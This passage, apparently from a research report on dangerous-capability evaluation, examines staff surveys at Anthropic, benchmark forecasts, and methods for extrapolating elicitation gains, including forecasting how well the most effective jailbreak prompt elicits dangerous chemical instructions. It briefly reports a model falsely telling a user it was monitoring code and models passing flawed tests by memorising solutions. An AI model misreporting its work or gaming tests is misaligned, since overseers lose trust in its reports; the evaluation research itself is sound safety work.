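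METR considered the other problems less serious, including the small sample of sixteen answers. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening line that their answers would help decide whether stricter safeguards applied, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. Both could have led respondents to give lower estimates. METR also thought people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct conversation than in a survey, although it saw no reason in the summaries to believe that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

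METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly said the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic thought this person was clearly answering a different question. METR thought it was inaccurate to say that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, and expected Anthropic to correct its report. In METR's wording, 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, and one never directly answered.

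Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was substantially automating any risky field of science. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, which if anything makes METR's criticism more credible and its agreement slightly less so.

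METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting people write any percentage. Free percentages seem better, because the employee's remark about avoiding very low numbers suggests that few trained forecasters would choose the <1% option, and an average of percentages would at least show whether the typical answer was 5% or 45%. METR also asked for a larger sample, neutral wording, and a description of how long respondents had used the model and what access they had. None of these changes would remove the incentive for staff to give low estimates, so a developer should also collect forecasts from people outside the company.

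METR also considered the question too narrow for the risk. AI could dramatically speed up research by running all the experiments while humans still choose the direction, and a survey about completely replacing a researcher would not cover this possibility.

### Eighteen answers about Claude Mythos Preview

The absence of alarming reports only partly tests the forecast for Opus 4.6, because the forecast assumed three months of work on the model's scaffolding, which probably never happened in full. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of that stronger model was available inside the company from 24 February, so staff had little reason to keep building tools for Opus 4.6.

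Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought it was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic did not follow up this time, but suspected that doing so would lower the numbers, as it had for Opus 4.6.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
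| Respondents | 16 | 18 |
| Already a replacement | 2 | 1 |
| Likely, or an even chance, within three months | 3 | 4 |
| Less likely | 11 | 13 |
| People Anthropic contacted afterwards | 5 | none |
| Average probability that fits the first answers | 22–66% | 17–53% |

The first answers are almost the same, with five positive responses each time, even though Anthropic considered Mythos Preview a striking advance on Opus 4.6. Staff may have raised their standards as they learned what research work the models still did badly. The surveys could also have missed a large rise in the share of staff with a positive view, because with samples this small, the 95% interval for the difference between the two shares is about 30 percentage points on either side.

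The second survey also had less influence on the decision. By then, Anthropic had revised its policy, and the threshold was now either the ability to replace its whole research staff or a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Replacing an entry-level researcher would fall well short of the first. Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on daily use of the model, which did not seem close to replacing researchers, particularly senior ones. It said it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

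### Would better elicitation fix the model's faults?

Anthropic addressed the three-month question more directly when explaining why Mythos Preview fell short. The model made strange choices, missed important points and gave wrong answers to direct questions. Several full-time staff had been working on such faults for months, and Anthropic did not believe that better elicitation or more persistent feedback would generally fix them.

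A failed search for large gains is better evidence than an opinion poll, and METR argues that a month without such gains is reassuring. But Anthropic's examples are mixed on whether better elicitation would fix the model's mistakes. In one, the user kept finding factual errors in the model's tutorial on computer chips after twice asking it to check the facts, so an instruction to check would not have been enough. In another, the model gave two confident and contradictory accounts of how Anthropic's interface handles consecutive messages, then found the right answer when the user asked it to run a test. That mistake looks spurious by METR's 2024 criteria, and a scaffold that makes the model test such claims might prevent it.

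Outside testers also found some room for improvement. They gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. They attributed the missing insight partly to poor judgement and overconfident conclusions, which fits Anthropic's view, and partly to a severe shortage of time, so they treated the result as a lower bound.

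Anthropic had also measured one large scaffold gain. In the kernel task, a model has to speed up a small program that runs heavy calculations on a chip. Opus 4.6's best speedup was 190-fold with the standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a human expert needs about 8 hours to reach a 200-fold speedup and about 40 hours to reach a 300-fold speedup. The experimental scaffold multiplied the speedup by 2.2, but the equivalent expert time rose at least fivefold, from just under 8 hours to more than 40. Anthropic took this as a sign that current tools were holding back some of the model's ability.

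Both figures are the best of several attempts, so they partly reflect luck. The older Opus 4.5 had reached 252 times with the standard scaffold, a third more than its successor, which gives an idea of how much these maxima vary. A gain of 2.2 times is much larger than that difference. It was also about as large as the gain from a new generation of model, since Mythos Preview reached 399 times with the standard scaffold.

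Staff could have known about this scaffold and still answered "unlikely" correctly. The kernel task has a clear goal and an exact score, so a scaffold can try many versions and keep the fastest. No such score exists for the weaknesses that survey respondents reported, which were poor taste, trouble revising plans when new information arrived, and losing track of large codebases. Some respondents thought Opus 4.6 had enough "raw power" for entry-level research but was held back by tooling, scaffolding and awareness of context, and they expected these limits to take significant effort to remove.

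It is unclear whether the respondents knew about the scaffold, though thezvi hoped they did. The scaffold already existed in February, so its effect was part of the capability the model could reach then, and a forecast for May should have started from there. If the respondents had used only the standard tools, their estimates left out a gain that Anthropic had already measured.

Other improvements made very little difference. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that a bug had limited some models to a context of 200,000 tokens when they could handle a million. After Anthropic fixed the bug and reran Opus 4.6, the model's error on the time series forecasting task fell only from 5.86 to 5.8, and its kernel result stayed at 190 times.

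### What Anthropic used after the surveys

In May 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 stated that the company had not run a new survey. Anthropic reasoned that its earlier conclusion, that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, also applied to Opus 4.8 because the new model was less capable. It compared the two models using an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. On a set of 11 benchmarks, Opus 4.8 scored 155.5 and Mythos Preview 158.3.

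This is reasonable for capabilities as measured today, but the kernel task shows how it could fail for a forecast. Opus 4.6 with the experimental scaffold outscored Mythos Preview with the standard scaffold, so a weaker model with better tools can overtake a stronger one. The index can't rule that out, because it doesn't measure how much each model would gain from three more months of elicitation.

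Anthropic also described five failures of Opus 4.8, chosen from problems that staff had flagged in about 5,600 sessions. In one, the model repeatedly told a user that it was monitoring some code changes when nothing was running. After a correction, it wrote itself a rule in its memory files and then broke it several times. Persistent memory is a standard scaffold technique, so this supports Anthropic's view that such faults resist simple fixes. But five selected examples can't show how common the faults are or whether they are becoming rarer.

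In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered example failures, the index trend, internal measures of how much AI speeds up research, and outside testing, but had no separate section for a staff survey. Anthropic judged the model well below its human engineers, and METR's tests were consistent with that. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 again made a comparison, describing the model as no more capable overall than Fable 5.

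By August, Anthropic had a scored test of how well its models could substitute for its researchers. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5, and 62.8% for an unreleased system called Model 2. A test like this is easier to check than a survey, and Anthropic could use it to measure elicitation gains by giving an old model a newer scaffold. But Anthropic had introduced Mythos 5 as the most capable model it had trained, and it scored 4.5 points below Mythos Preview. Until the reason is clear, a gain of a few points from three months of scaffold work would be hard to distinguish from noise.

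## A 2025 forecast with weak and strong elicitation, checked against 2026 scores

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, published in February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues forecast how well the best AI agents would do on public benchmarks in January 2026. They made one forecast for agents with a simple scaffold and another for agents that people had worked hard to improve, so the difference between the two is a forecast of the elicitation gap. These forecasts are easier to check than Anthropic's staff estimates because they give scores and dates.

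The forecast used three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and the agent has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. Cybench has 40 exercises from hacking competitions. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine learning research, where a score of 1 matches a human expert.

### From release date to success rate

The method first uses a straight line to predict a model's general capability from its release date. It then uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to convert that capability into a success rate:

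$$z = c\,x + d, \qquad y = \sigma(e\,z + f)$$

Here $x$ is the release date, $z$ the general capability score, $y$ the success rate, and $\sigma$ the same function as in METR's time horizon fit. The researchers estimated $c$ and $d$ only from frontier models, meaning models that no earlier model had beaten. They estimated $e$ and $f$ from all their models, because they expected general capability to relate to success in the same way for frontier models as for others.

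Combining the two equations gives a sigmoid in time, so the odds of success (the success rate divided by the failure rate) grow by a constant factor each year. For example, the simple-scaffold forecast for SWE-bench Verified rises from 54% in January 2026 to 90% in January 2028, so the odds grow from about 1.2 to 9, or by a factor of about 2.8 a year.

### Choosing the method by backtesting

Pimpale and colleagues compared six versions of the method. Each started from either a model's release date or its pretraining compute. Some versions predicted the benchmark score directly, while others first predicted the model's Chatbot Arena rating or a single number summarising its results on several other benchmarks.

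For the backtest, they took 38 models with scores on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. They sorted the models into four groups by release date, fitted each version to the earlier groups, and forecast the next one. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for frontier models, in percentage points.

| Intermediate step | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
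|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Summary of other benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The summary of other benchmarks did best, but the researchers chose the Arena rating because almost every public frontier model has one. They used release dates because most leading developers no longer disclose training compute.

This backtest only weakly supports a forecast of agents a year ahead. Some of its test periods lasted only two months, and none of the six tests involved agents. The Arena rating, which reflects how much people like a model's answers, is also a noisy predictor of agent performance. In the researchers' scaffold, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 27% of SWE-bench Verified and GPT-4o mini solved 8%, even though Claude's rating was slightly lower (1268 versus 1274).

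### How one forecast became two

For the low-elicitation forecast, the researchers ran 17 models in a single scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. They limited each run to 50 messages and 2 million tokens, and didn't generate several solutions to choose from. For the high-elicitation forecast, they added the best results from public leaderboards. The teams behind those results had often designed scaffolds for the specific benchmark, with separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and retrying.

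The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold known to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 62%. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found almost the same range in the leaderboard's records, where nine scaffolds using Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 34% and 63% of the tasks. Three submissions of one scaffold with this model, from different dates, solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. Some of that spread may come from an update to the model, since the leaderboard's labels don't record versions consistently. But it suggests that work on a single scaffold can raise its score by many percentage points.

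Pimpale and colleagues forecast that SWE-bench Verified scores in January 2026 would be 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. (They round these to 55% and 85% in their introduction.) Their two forecasts for Cybench were much closer, at 55% and 66%, which they explained by saying that far less effort had gone into eliciting performance on that benchmark.

That explanation is plausible, because the high-elicitation forecast could include only improvements that somebody had already made. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, two weeks of concentrated work on prompts, tools and scaffold design raised one model's score on the institute's own hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold also needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate. An evaluator who sees a small gap between weak and strong elicitation on a new benchmark should therefore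 find out how much work has gone into elicitation before concluding that more would add little.

### The scores at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best reported scores at the end of 2025 and the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people, many of them early in their AI careers.

| Benchmark | Low elicitation | High elicitation | Survey median | Best reported score |
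|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The high-elicitation forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The survey missed in the same directions, so averaging the two forecasts would hardly have helped. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, also overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

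Survey respondents forecast RE-Bench scores much more accurately than the fitted curve did. The curve relied on scores that METR had obtained for eight models without much elicitation, and Pimpale and colleagues warned that it didn't account for models that reason at length. Some of the more optimistic respondents expected those models to do well. The match with the survey is less exact than it looks, because the score of 1.13 covers only five of the seven problems.

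On Cybench, the best model in the researchers' own tests had solved only 8 of the 40 exercises (20%). Fitting a sigmoid to scores between 0 and 20% means extrapolating the whole steep middle of the curve, so a large error is unsurprising. The outcome doesn't show that missing elicitation work caused the underestimate, since better models could also have caused it.

### How the low-elicitation forecast did

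Scores from developers and specialised agents can't test the low-elicitation forecast. The nearest check is a leaderboard for which the SWE-bench project itself runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, a simple loop with only a command line. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5 first with 76.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 fourth with 75.6%.

The forecast of 54% for January 2026 was about 23 points too low. The forecast curve reaches 77% around January 2027 and 90% in January 2028, so the actual score of 77% came about eleven months early. By September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% with mini-SWE-agent, at least sixteen months before the forecast date for 90%.

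The scaffold still counts as simple, and is arguably simpler than the one from 2025, which also had a file editor. But most of the leading entries in February ran with a high reasoning setting, so they used more computation before each action than most models of 2024 could. This is probably part of why the forecast was too low. A larger token budget probably doesn't explain the 97%, because Opus 5 used about 1.1 million tokens per task on average, and Pimpale and colleagues had allowed 2 million.

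The two errors on SWE-bench Verified had opposite signs, so the forecast of the gap between weak and strong elicitation was off by more than either forecast alone. The forecast curves implied a gap of 33 points in January 2026. Opus 4.6 scored 75.6% in mini-SWE-agent, and Anthropic reported 80.8%, about 5 points higher. Someone may have built a better scaffold for Opus 4.6 than Anthropic used, but a 33-point gain over 75.6% was impossible because it would exceed 100%.

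### Did the dates fall inside the intervals?

Pimpale and colleagues gave 95% intervals for the dates on which agents would reach a high score, but not for the scores they forecast for January 2026. The SWE-bench and Cybench rows below are for high elicitation. For low elicitation, they gave only central dates for reaching 90%, which were January 2028 on SWE-bench and June 2027 on Cybench.

| Target | Central forecast | 95% interval | Outcome |
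|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | 93.9% in April 2026 |
| 90% on Cybench | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 | 100% in April 2026 |
| Human expert level on RE-Bench | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 | 1.13 by the end of 2025 |

Both April scores come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April. The SWE-bench date is very close to the central forecast, but progress was much less smooth than the curve. The best reported score stayed at about 81% for months, then rose 13 points with one model.

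The Cybench result is at the edge of its forecast interval, and the forecast would have missed if an earlier model had already passed 90%. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 exercises because of infrastructure limits, and Mythos Preview solved all 35 in each of ten attempts. Failing the other five would have given it a score of 87.5%, and solving one of them would have brought it to 90%. Anthropic had turned off extended thinking for these runs, although the model could still use a separate tool to pause and think. The score therefore doesn't seem to depend on exceptional elicitation.

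All three milestones fell within their forecast intervals, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the RE-Bench interval spans almost eight years and the other two span about two and three years. The distributions were also skewed towards long delays, but two of the three milestones came at least eight months before the central date. The intervals left less room for early arrivals than for late ones, although forecasting a milestone too late is the more dangerous error for a safety evaluator.

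### What a SWE-bench score above 84% means

Flawed tasks make the SWE-bench outcome harder to interpret than it appears from the dates. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that experienced engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. In one task, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so they reject a correct repair that uses any other name.

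That proportion is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If a model could pass none of them, its maximum score would be about 84%. Mythos Preview failed only about 30 tasks in total, so it must have passed at least 50 of the flawed ones. A model can pass a flawed task by guessing what the tests expect or by remembering the published solution. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some tasks or their original fixes from memory.

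Epoch AI had doubted that flawed tasks explained why scores stopped near 81% in 2025. It cited estimates that 5–10% of the tasks were faulty, and noted that 87% had been solved by at least one model. The later scores confirm that 81% was not a hard limit, but they don't show how many of the additional passes reflect better software engineering.

Anthropic checked for memorisation by comparing each of Mythos Preview's solutions with the original one. Removing the suspicious tasks, which made up 8–15% of each SWE-bench variant checked, reduced the model's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set whose reference solutions are less exposed, Mythos Preview scored 77.8%, compared with 53.4% for Opus 4.6. So most of the improvement seems to be real, even if the 93.9% is inflated. Cybench's exercises also come from public competitions, but the card describes no similar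 check for them.

Other differences matter less. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, developers have often left out tasks that wouldn't run on their systems, so GPT-5's score covers 477 tasks instead of 500. Liu and colleagues found that repeated submissions of the same scaffold and model typically differed by 5.4 points. The high-elicitation forecast's error of 6 points is barely larger than that, but the low-elicitation forecast's error of 23 points is far too large to explain this way.

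### Does today's elicited score predict tomorrow's ordinary score?

AISI suggests in its elicitation protocol that elicitation experiments could be a cheap way to forecast how future models will perform. If a team can get a score of 60% from today's model with a lot of work, a later model may reach 60% in a simple scaffold. An evaluator could then predict the next model's ordinary performance without fitting a trend.

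AISI's comparison on SWE-bench gives this idea mixed support. The institute tracked the strongest model in a simple scaffold and the strongest agent anyone had built. Historically, even the newest model in the simple scaffold didn't match the best agent of the previous generation, so an evaluator who used the elicited score to forecast the next model's score in the simple scaffold would have forecast too high. The difference between the strongest agent and the strongest model in the simple scaffold peaked at almost 40% in late 2024, then began to shrink. AISI couldn't tell whether scaffolds were becoming less useful, the benchmark was running out of hard tasks, or scaffold developers hadn't caught up with the newest models.

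AISI doesn't express the lead in months, but published scores put an upper limit on it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 62% with the best scaffold in 2024. By February 2026, ten models had reached at least 70% in mini-SWE-agent, so the lead was no more than about fourteen months. The best reported score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%. Several models scored well above that in mini-SWE-agent by September 2026, so the second lead was at most about eight months. The true leads could be much shorter, because these are the dates of published results and earlier models may have reached the same scores. Two upper limits are also too few to establish a trend. As long as models keep improving, some later model will eventually match almost any elicited score, so the idea is useful as a forecast only if it includes a date.

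The gap shrank by more than scores approaching 100% would explain. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the odds of success with the best scaffold were about 3.3 times those with the simple one. For Opus 4.6, the odds at Anthropic's reported score are only about 1.4 times those in mini-SWE-agent. The gap also shrank on SWE-bench Pro, where scores were still far from the maximum. In the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, OpenAI's Codex tool beat a plain command-line scaffold by 25 points with GPT-5 but only 4 points with GPT-5.4. The smaller versions of GPT-5.4 still gained 12 and 15 points from Codex, so strong models may no longer need some of the help that weaker models need.

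This makes it risky to apply an old elicitation gap to a new model. Multiplying the odds for Opus 4.6 in mini-SWE-agent by the factor of 3.3 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives a forecast of 91%, 10 points above Anthropic's figure. Liu and colleagues found the same problem when comparing scaffolds. One scaffold beat another by 19 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but by 10 with Claude Sonnet 4, and some pairs of scaffolds reversed rank when the model changed.

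AISI found that larger token budgets help newer models more than older ones at hacking, and that models solved about 8% of its hacking tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. Pimpale and colleagues allowed 2 million tokens on Cybench, which would have cut off such attempts. A better scaffold may therefore add less to a strong model than it used to, while a larger budget may add more, and a single "high elicitation" curve can't show these effects separately.

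## Predicting large elicitation budgets from small ones

An evaluator can also forecast how much a model's score would rise if people spent more on eliciting it today, by giving it more attempts, more tokens or more training. This forecast extrapolates over effort rather than calendar time, so the damping used for trends over months doesn't apply. It is easier to check, because anyone with enough money can run the larger test immediately. Evaluators still need the forecast because a popular model answers far more requests than any testing team could send it.

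### Why a few attempts mislead

The simplest way to spend more is to try again. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

The figure for a whole benchmark is the average over its tasks. A user could achieve this figure only if they can recognise a success.

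Suppose a model has a 1% chance of success on every task in a set. With 100 attempts at each, it solves 63% of them. In a second set, the model has a 2% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest. The average success rate is still 1%, but with 100 attempts at each task the model solves only 43%, and it can't solve more than half with any number of attempts.

Given ten attempts at each task, the model would solve 9.6% of the first set and 9.1% of the second. With 100 tasks, the standard error of either figure is about 3 points, so an evaluator who stopped at ten attempts could not tell which set they were testing.

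It is also hard to tell a difficult task from an impossible one. METR now runs each model six times on every task in its time horizon tests. A model with a true success rate of 10% on a task has a 53% chance of failing all six runs.

### Estimating the spread of difficulty

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of predicting pass@k from few attempts. It used existing records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems, taken from programming contests, competition mathematics and a collection of harmful requests that models are supposed to refuse. For each of several models, it compared predictions from a small sample of the attempts with the result from all 10,000.

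The usual method plots the logarithm of pass@k against the logarithm of $k$, fits a straight line, and extends it to larger $k$. It did particularly badly and often predicted success rates above 100%. One reason is that the relationship may be linear only at large $k$, where the evaluator has no data. Another is that all the points come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, but the regression treats them as independent.

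Kazdan and colleagues instead estimated how success rates are spread across the tasks. They assumed that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, and chose its two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, to make the observed successes as likely as possible. The prediction is then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{B}(\alpha,\ \beta + k)}{\mathrm{B}(\alpha,\ \beta)}$$

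where $\mathrm{B}$ is the beta function. They also gave each new attempt to one of the tasks with the fewest successes so far. At large $k$ the hard tasks decide the result, because a model with a 25% chance on a task is almost as certain to solve it within 100 attempts as a model with a 75% chance.

Their predictions were the most accurate across the models and datasets, but they couldn't tell how much of the benefit came from the new sampling rule and how much from the better fit. The method can still fail on a set like the second one above. In the table, the straight line passes through the true values at one and ten attempts, and the beta distribution has the same average and spread as the true success rates.

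| Attempts | True share solved | Straight line on logarithms | Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.2% |
| 100 | 43% | 84% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 765% | 91% |

The beta distribution is much better at 100 attempts but badly wrong at 1,000. It gives every task some chance of success, so its predicted score always approaches 100% as attempts increase. Kazdan and colleagues make the same assumption and acknowledge that the fitted distribution may not match the real one. Even with 10,000 attempts, they couldn't reliably distinguish a success rate of one in 100,000 from zero. The method is therefore useful for predicting how quickly a model's score rises with more attempts, but not where it will level off.

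The formula also requires independent attempts, so it doesn't cover an agent that learns from its failures, for example by reading an error message and repairing its program.

### From a thousand prompts to ninety thousand

Users also write different prompts, and one user may find a much better prompt than the testers did. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tried to forecast how well the most effective prompt among tens of thousands would work from tests of at most 1,000 prompts.

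They define a prompt's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour in question, such as giving useful instructions for making a dangerous chemical. For most prompts this is tiny, so the risk comes mainly from the few highest values. Extreme-value statistics, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century, describes how the largest value in a sample grows with the size of the sample. Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ into a score and fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test:

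$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p), \qquad \ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

Here $\psi_n$ is the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, and $a$ and $b$ are the fitted constants. The line implies that $-\ln p$ shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. Suppose the best prompt in 100 works once in $10^6$ tries and the best in 1,000 works once in $10^4$. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. Each further tenfold increase cuts it by another third, to 2.67 and then 1.78, so the best prompt in 10,000 should work about once in 460 tries, and the best in 100,000 about once in 60.

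To test this, the researchers had a Claude model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts missed by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by more than three on average, so the method is usually roughly right but occasionally very wrong. Most of these probabilities were so small that even large relative errors made little absolute difference, and the average absolute error was under 0.02.

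A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. In a related experiment, Jones and colleagues noticed that their forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further they extrapolated, which is better for a safety evaluator than forecasting too low.

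Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute but is unrealistic. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the best prompt would work more than half the time.

The same forecasts can guide how to spend an elicitation budget. When choosing between many prompts from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one, the method picked the better option 63% of the time, whereas always choosing the option that won more often would have been right 54% of the time. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the method was right 79% of the time.

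All the prompts in each experiment came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when it fails. The forecast therefore covers more effort of the same kind. It can't account for a new jailbreaking technique, just as pass@k can't account for a better scaffold.

### Predicting a training run from its first half

Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning is a more expensive form of elicitation. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-chip time (GPU-hours) to study how a model's score rises during such training. They fitted a curve that levels off:

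$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R(C)$ is the share of correct answers after training with compute $C$, $R_0$ is the starting score and $A$ is the ceiling. The model reaches half of its eventual gain at $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The model was tested throughout training on 1,000 mathematics problems kept out of the training set.

In the longest run, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the rest of the run. The fitted ceiling was 64.5%. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, put the ceiling at 100% when fitted to the same results. Excluding the first 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power law's ceiling to 74% but left the first curve's at 64.5%.

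This is a good result for the curve, but the forecast was easier than "predicting the second half" suggests. According to the fitted values, the model had already made about 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours, and the second half added only about 5% more. A larger model also followed its forecast, from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, but it had already made about 90% of its gain when the forecast began. Forecasting from only the first tenth of a curve is much harder.

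Khatri and colleagues also found that some settings did well early but were later overtaken. These included how long the model's answers could be during training and the batch size, which is the amount of material the model learns from in each update. The last column below follows from their fitted values.

| Training setting | GPU-hours to reach half the gain | Ceiling | Share of eventual gain made by 4,000 GPU-hours |
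|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (14,000-token answers, batch of 768) | 2,542 | 61.0% | 70% |
| Longer answers (32,000 tokens) | 11,272 | 64.5% | 12% |
| Larger batch (2,048) | 10,909 | 64.5% | 15% |

Someone who compared the three settings at 4,000 GPU-hours would have chosen the standard setting, which has the lowest ceiling. The ceilings differ by 3.5 points, and repeated runs suggest an error of about 2 points. An evaluator who picks the best of several elicitation methods on a small budget can make the same mistake, even if luck hasn't inflated any of the scores, because the methods' curves cross.

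The curve works only for training that stays stable. The researchers' original recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and one modelled on DeepSeek's after about 6,000. A smooth curve fitted to the early results wouldn't predict either failure. The forecasts are also limited to new problems of the same kind as those in training. On other tests, runs with small batches stopped improving early while their scores on these new problems were still rising.

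### Scores at larger token budgets

Evaluators of agents mostly need to know what happens when they raise the token limit. Tests since 2024 have given very different answers.

| Models | Tasks | Largest budget (tokens) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 agents (METR, 2024) | fairly easy agent tasks | 500,000 | levelled off by the limit |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (METR, 2025) | software tasks | 32 million | modest gains beyond 5 million |
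| Ten models from 2025–26 (AISI) | separate hacking exercises | 50 million | all still improving |
| Five models from 2025–26 (AISI) | one long simulated network attack | 100 million | three still improving |

As of 2024, METR's results showed that half a million tokens was enough for the agents and tasks it had tested. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), written with the AI security company Irregular, many models used to level off quickly, so a larger budget rarely changed the result. In their new tests on hacking tasks, larger budgets helped both older and newer models, but the newer ones gained more. Recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than was typical. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the budget at which one generation of models levels off will be enough for the next.

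The token counts in the table aren't fully comparable. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens partly because the interface METR used made the scaffold use more tokens per action, and it warns against comparing absolute token use between models. Its most elaborate GPT-4 agents also used about twice as many tokens for the same number of steps, because a second copy of the model also had to read everything. Some of the apparent growth from 500,000 to 5 million therefore reflects differences in what the token counts measure.

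The standard for "still improving" is also low. McFadyen and colleagues, who analysed the two AISI sets, counted a model as improving if its gain over the last doubling of the budget was equivalent to at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. A model could meet this standard by gaining a third of a percentage point in that doubling.

A curve can flatten for opposite reasons, as happened on the network attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. McFadyen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models, levelled off, probably because it couldn't do the later steps. Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, levelled off only after completing most of the steps. AISI had earlier found a different version of Mythos Preview still improving at 100 million tokens, so a plateau can appear or move between two versions with the same name.

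AISI also found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task is proportional to the time a human needs, raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1, so a 20-hour task needs roughly 8 to 20 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. No model that AISI tested finished the network attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. If a benchmark has many one-hour tasks, a few 20-hour tasks and nothing in between, its curve could flatten and then rise again. An evaluator who stopped on the flat part would wrongly conclude that the model had reached its limit.

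### How the scaffold can create a plateau

Some plateaus come from how evaluators run the test. For instance, an agent that can't summarise its earlier work will run out of room in its context window even if it has plenty of tokens left in its budget. AISI and Irregular both avoided this by using scaffolds that shorten the agent's history.

McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run after three or more near-identical answers in a row. On four of their five main benchmarks, over 90% of the unsolved runs ended this way, so the models had mostly stopped producing new answers before they ran out of tokens. On TerminalBench, more than a third of the unsolved runs used up the whole budget. More tokens are therefore more likely to help on TerminalBench, while the other four benchmarks may need a scaffold that gets the model to try something different.

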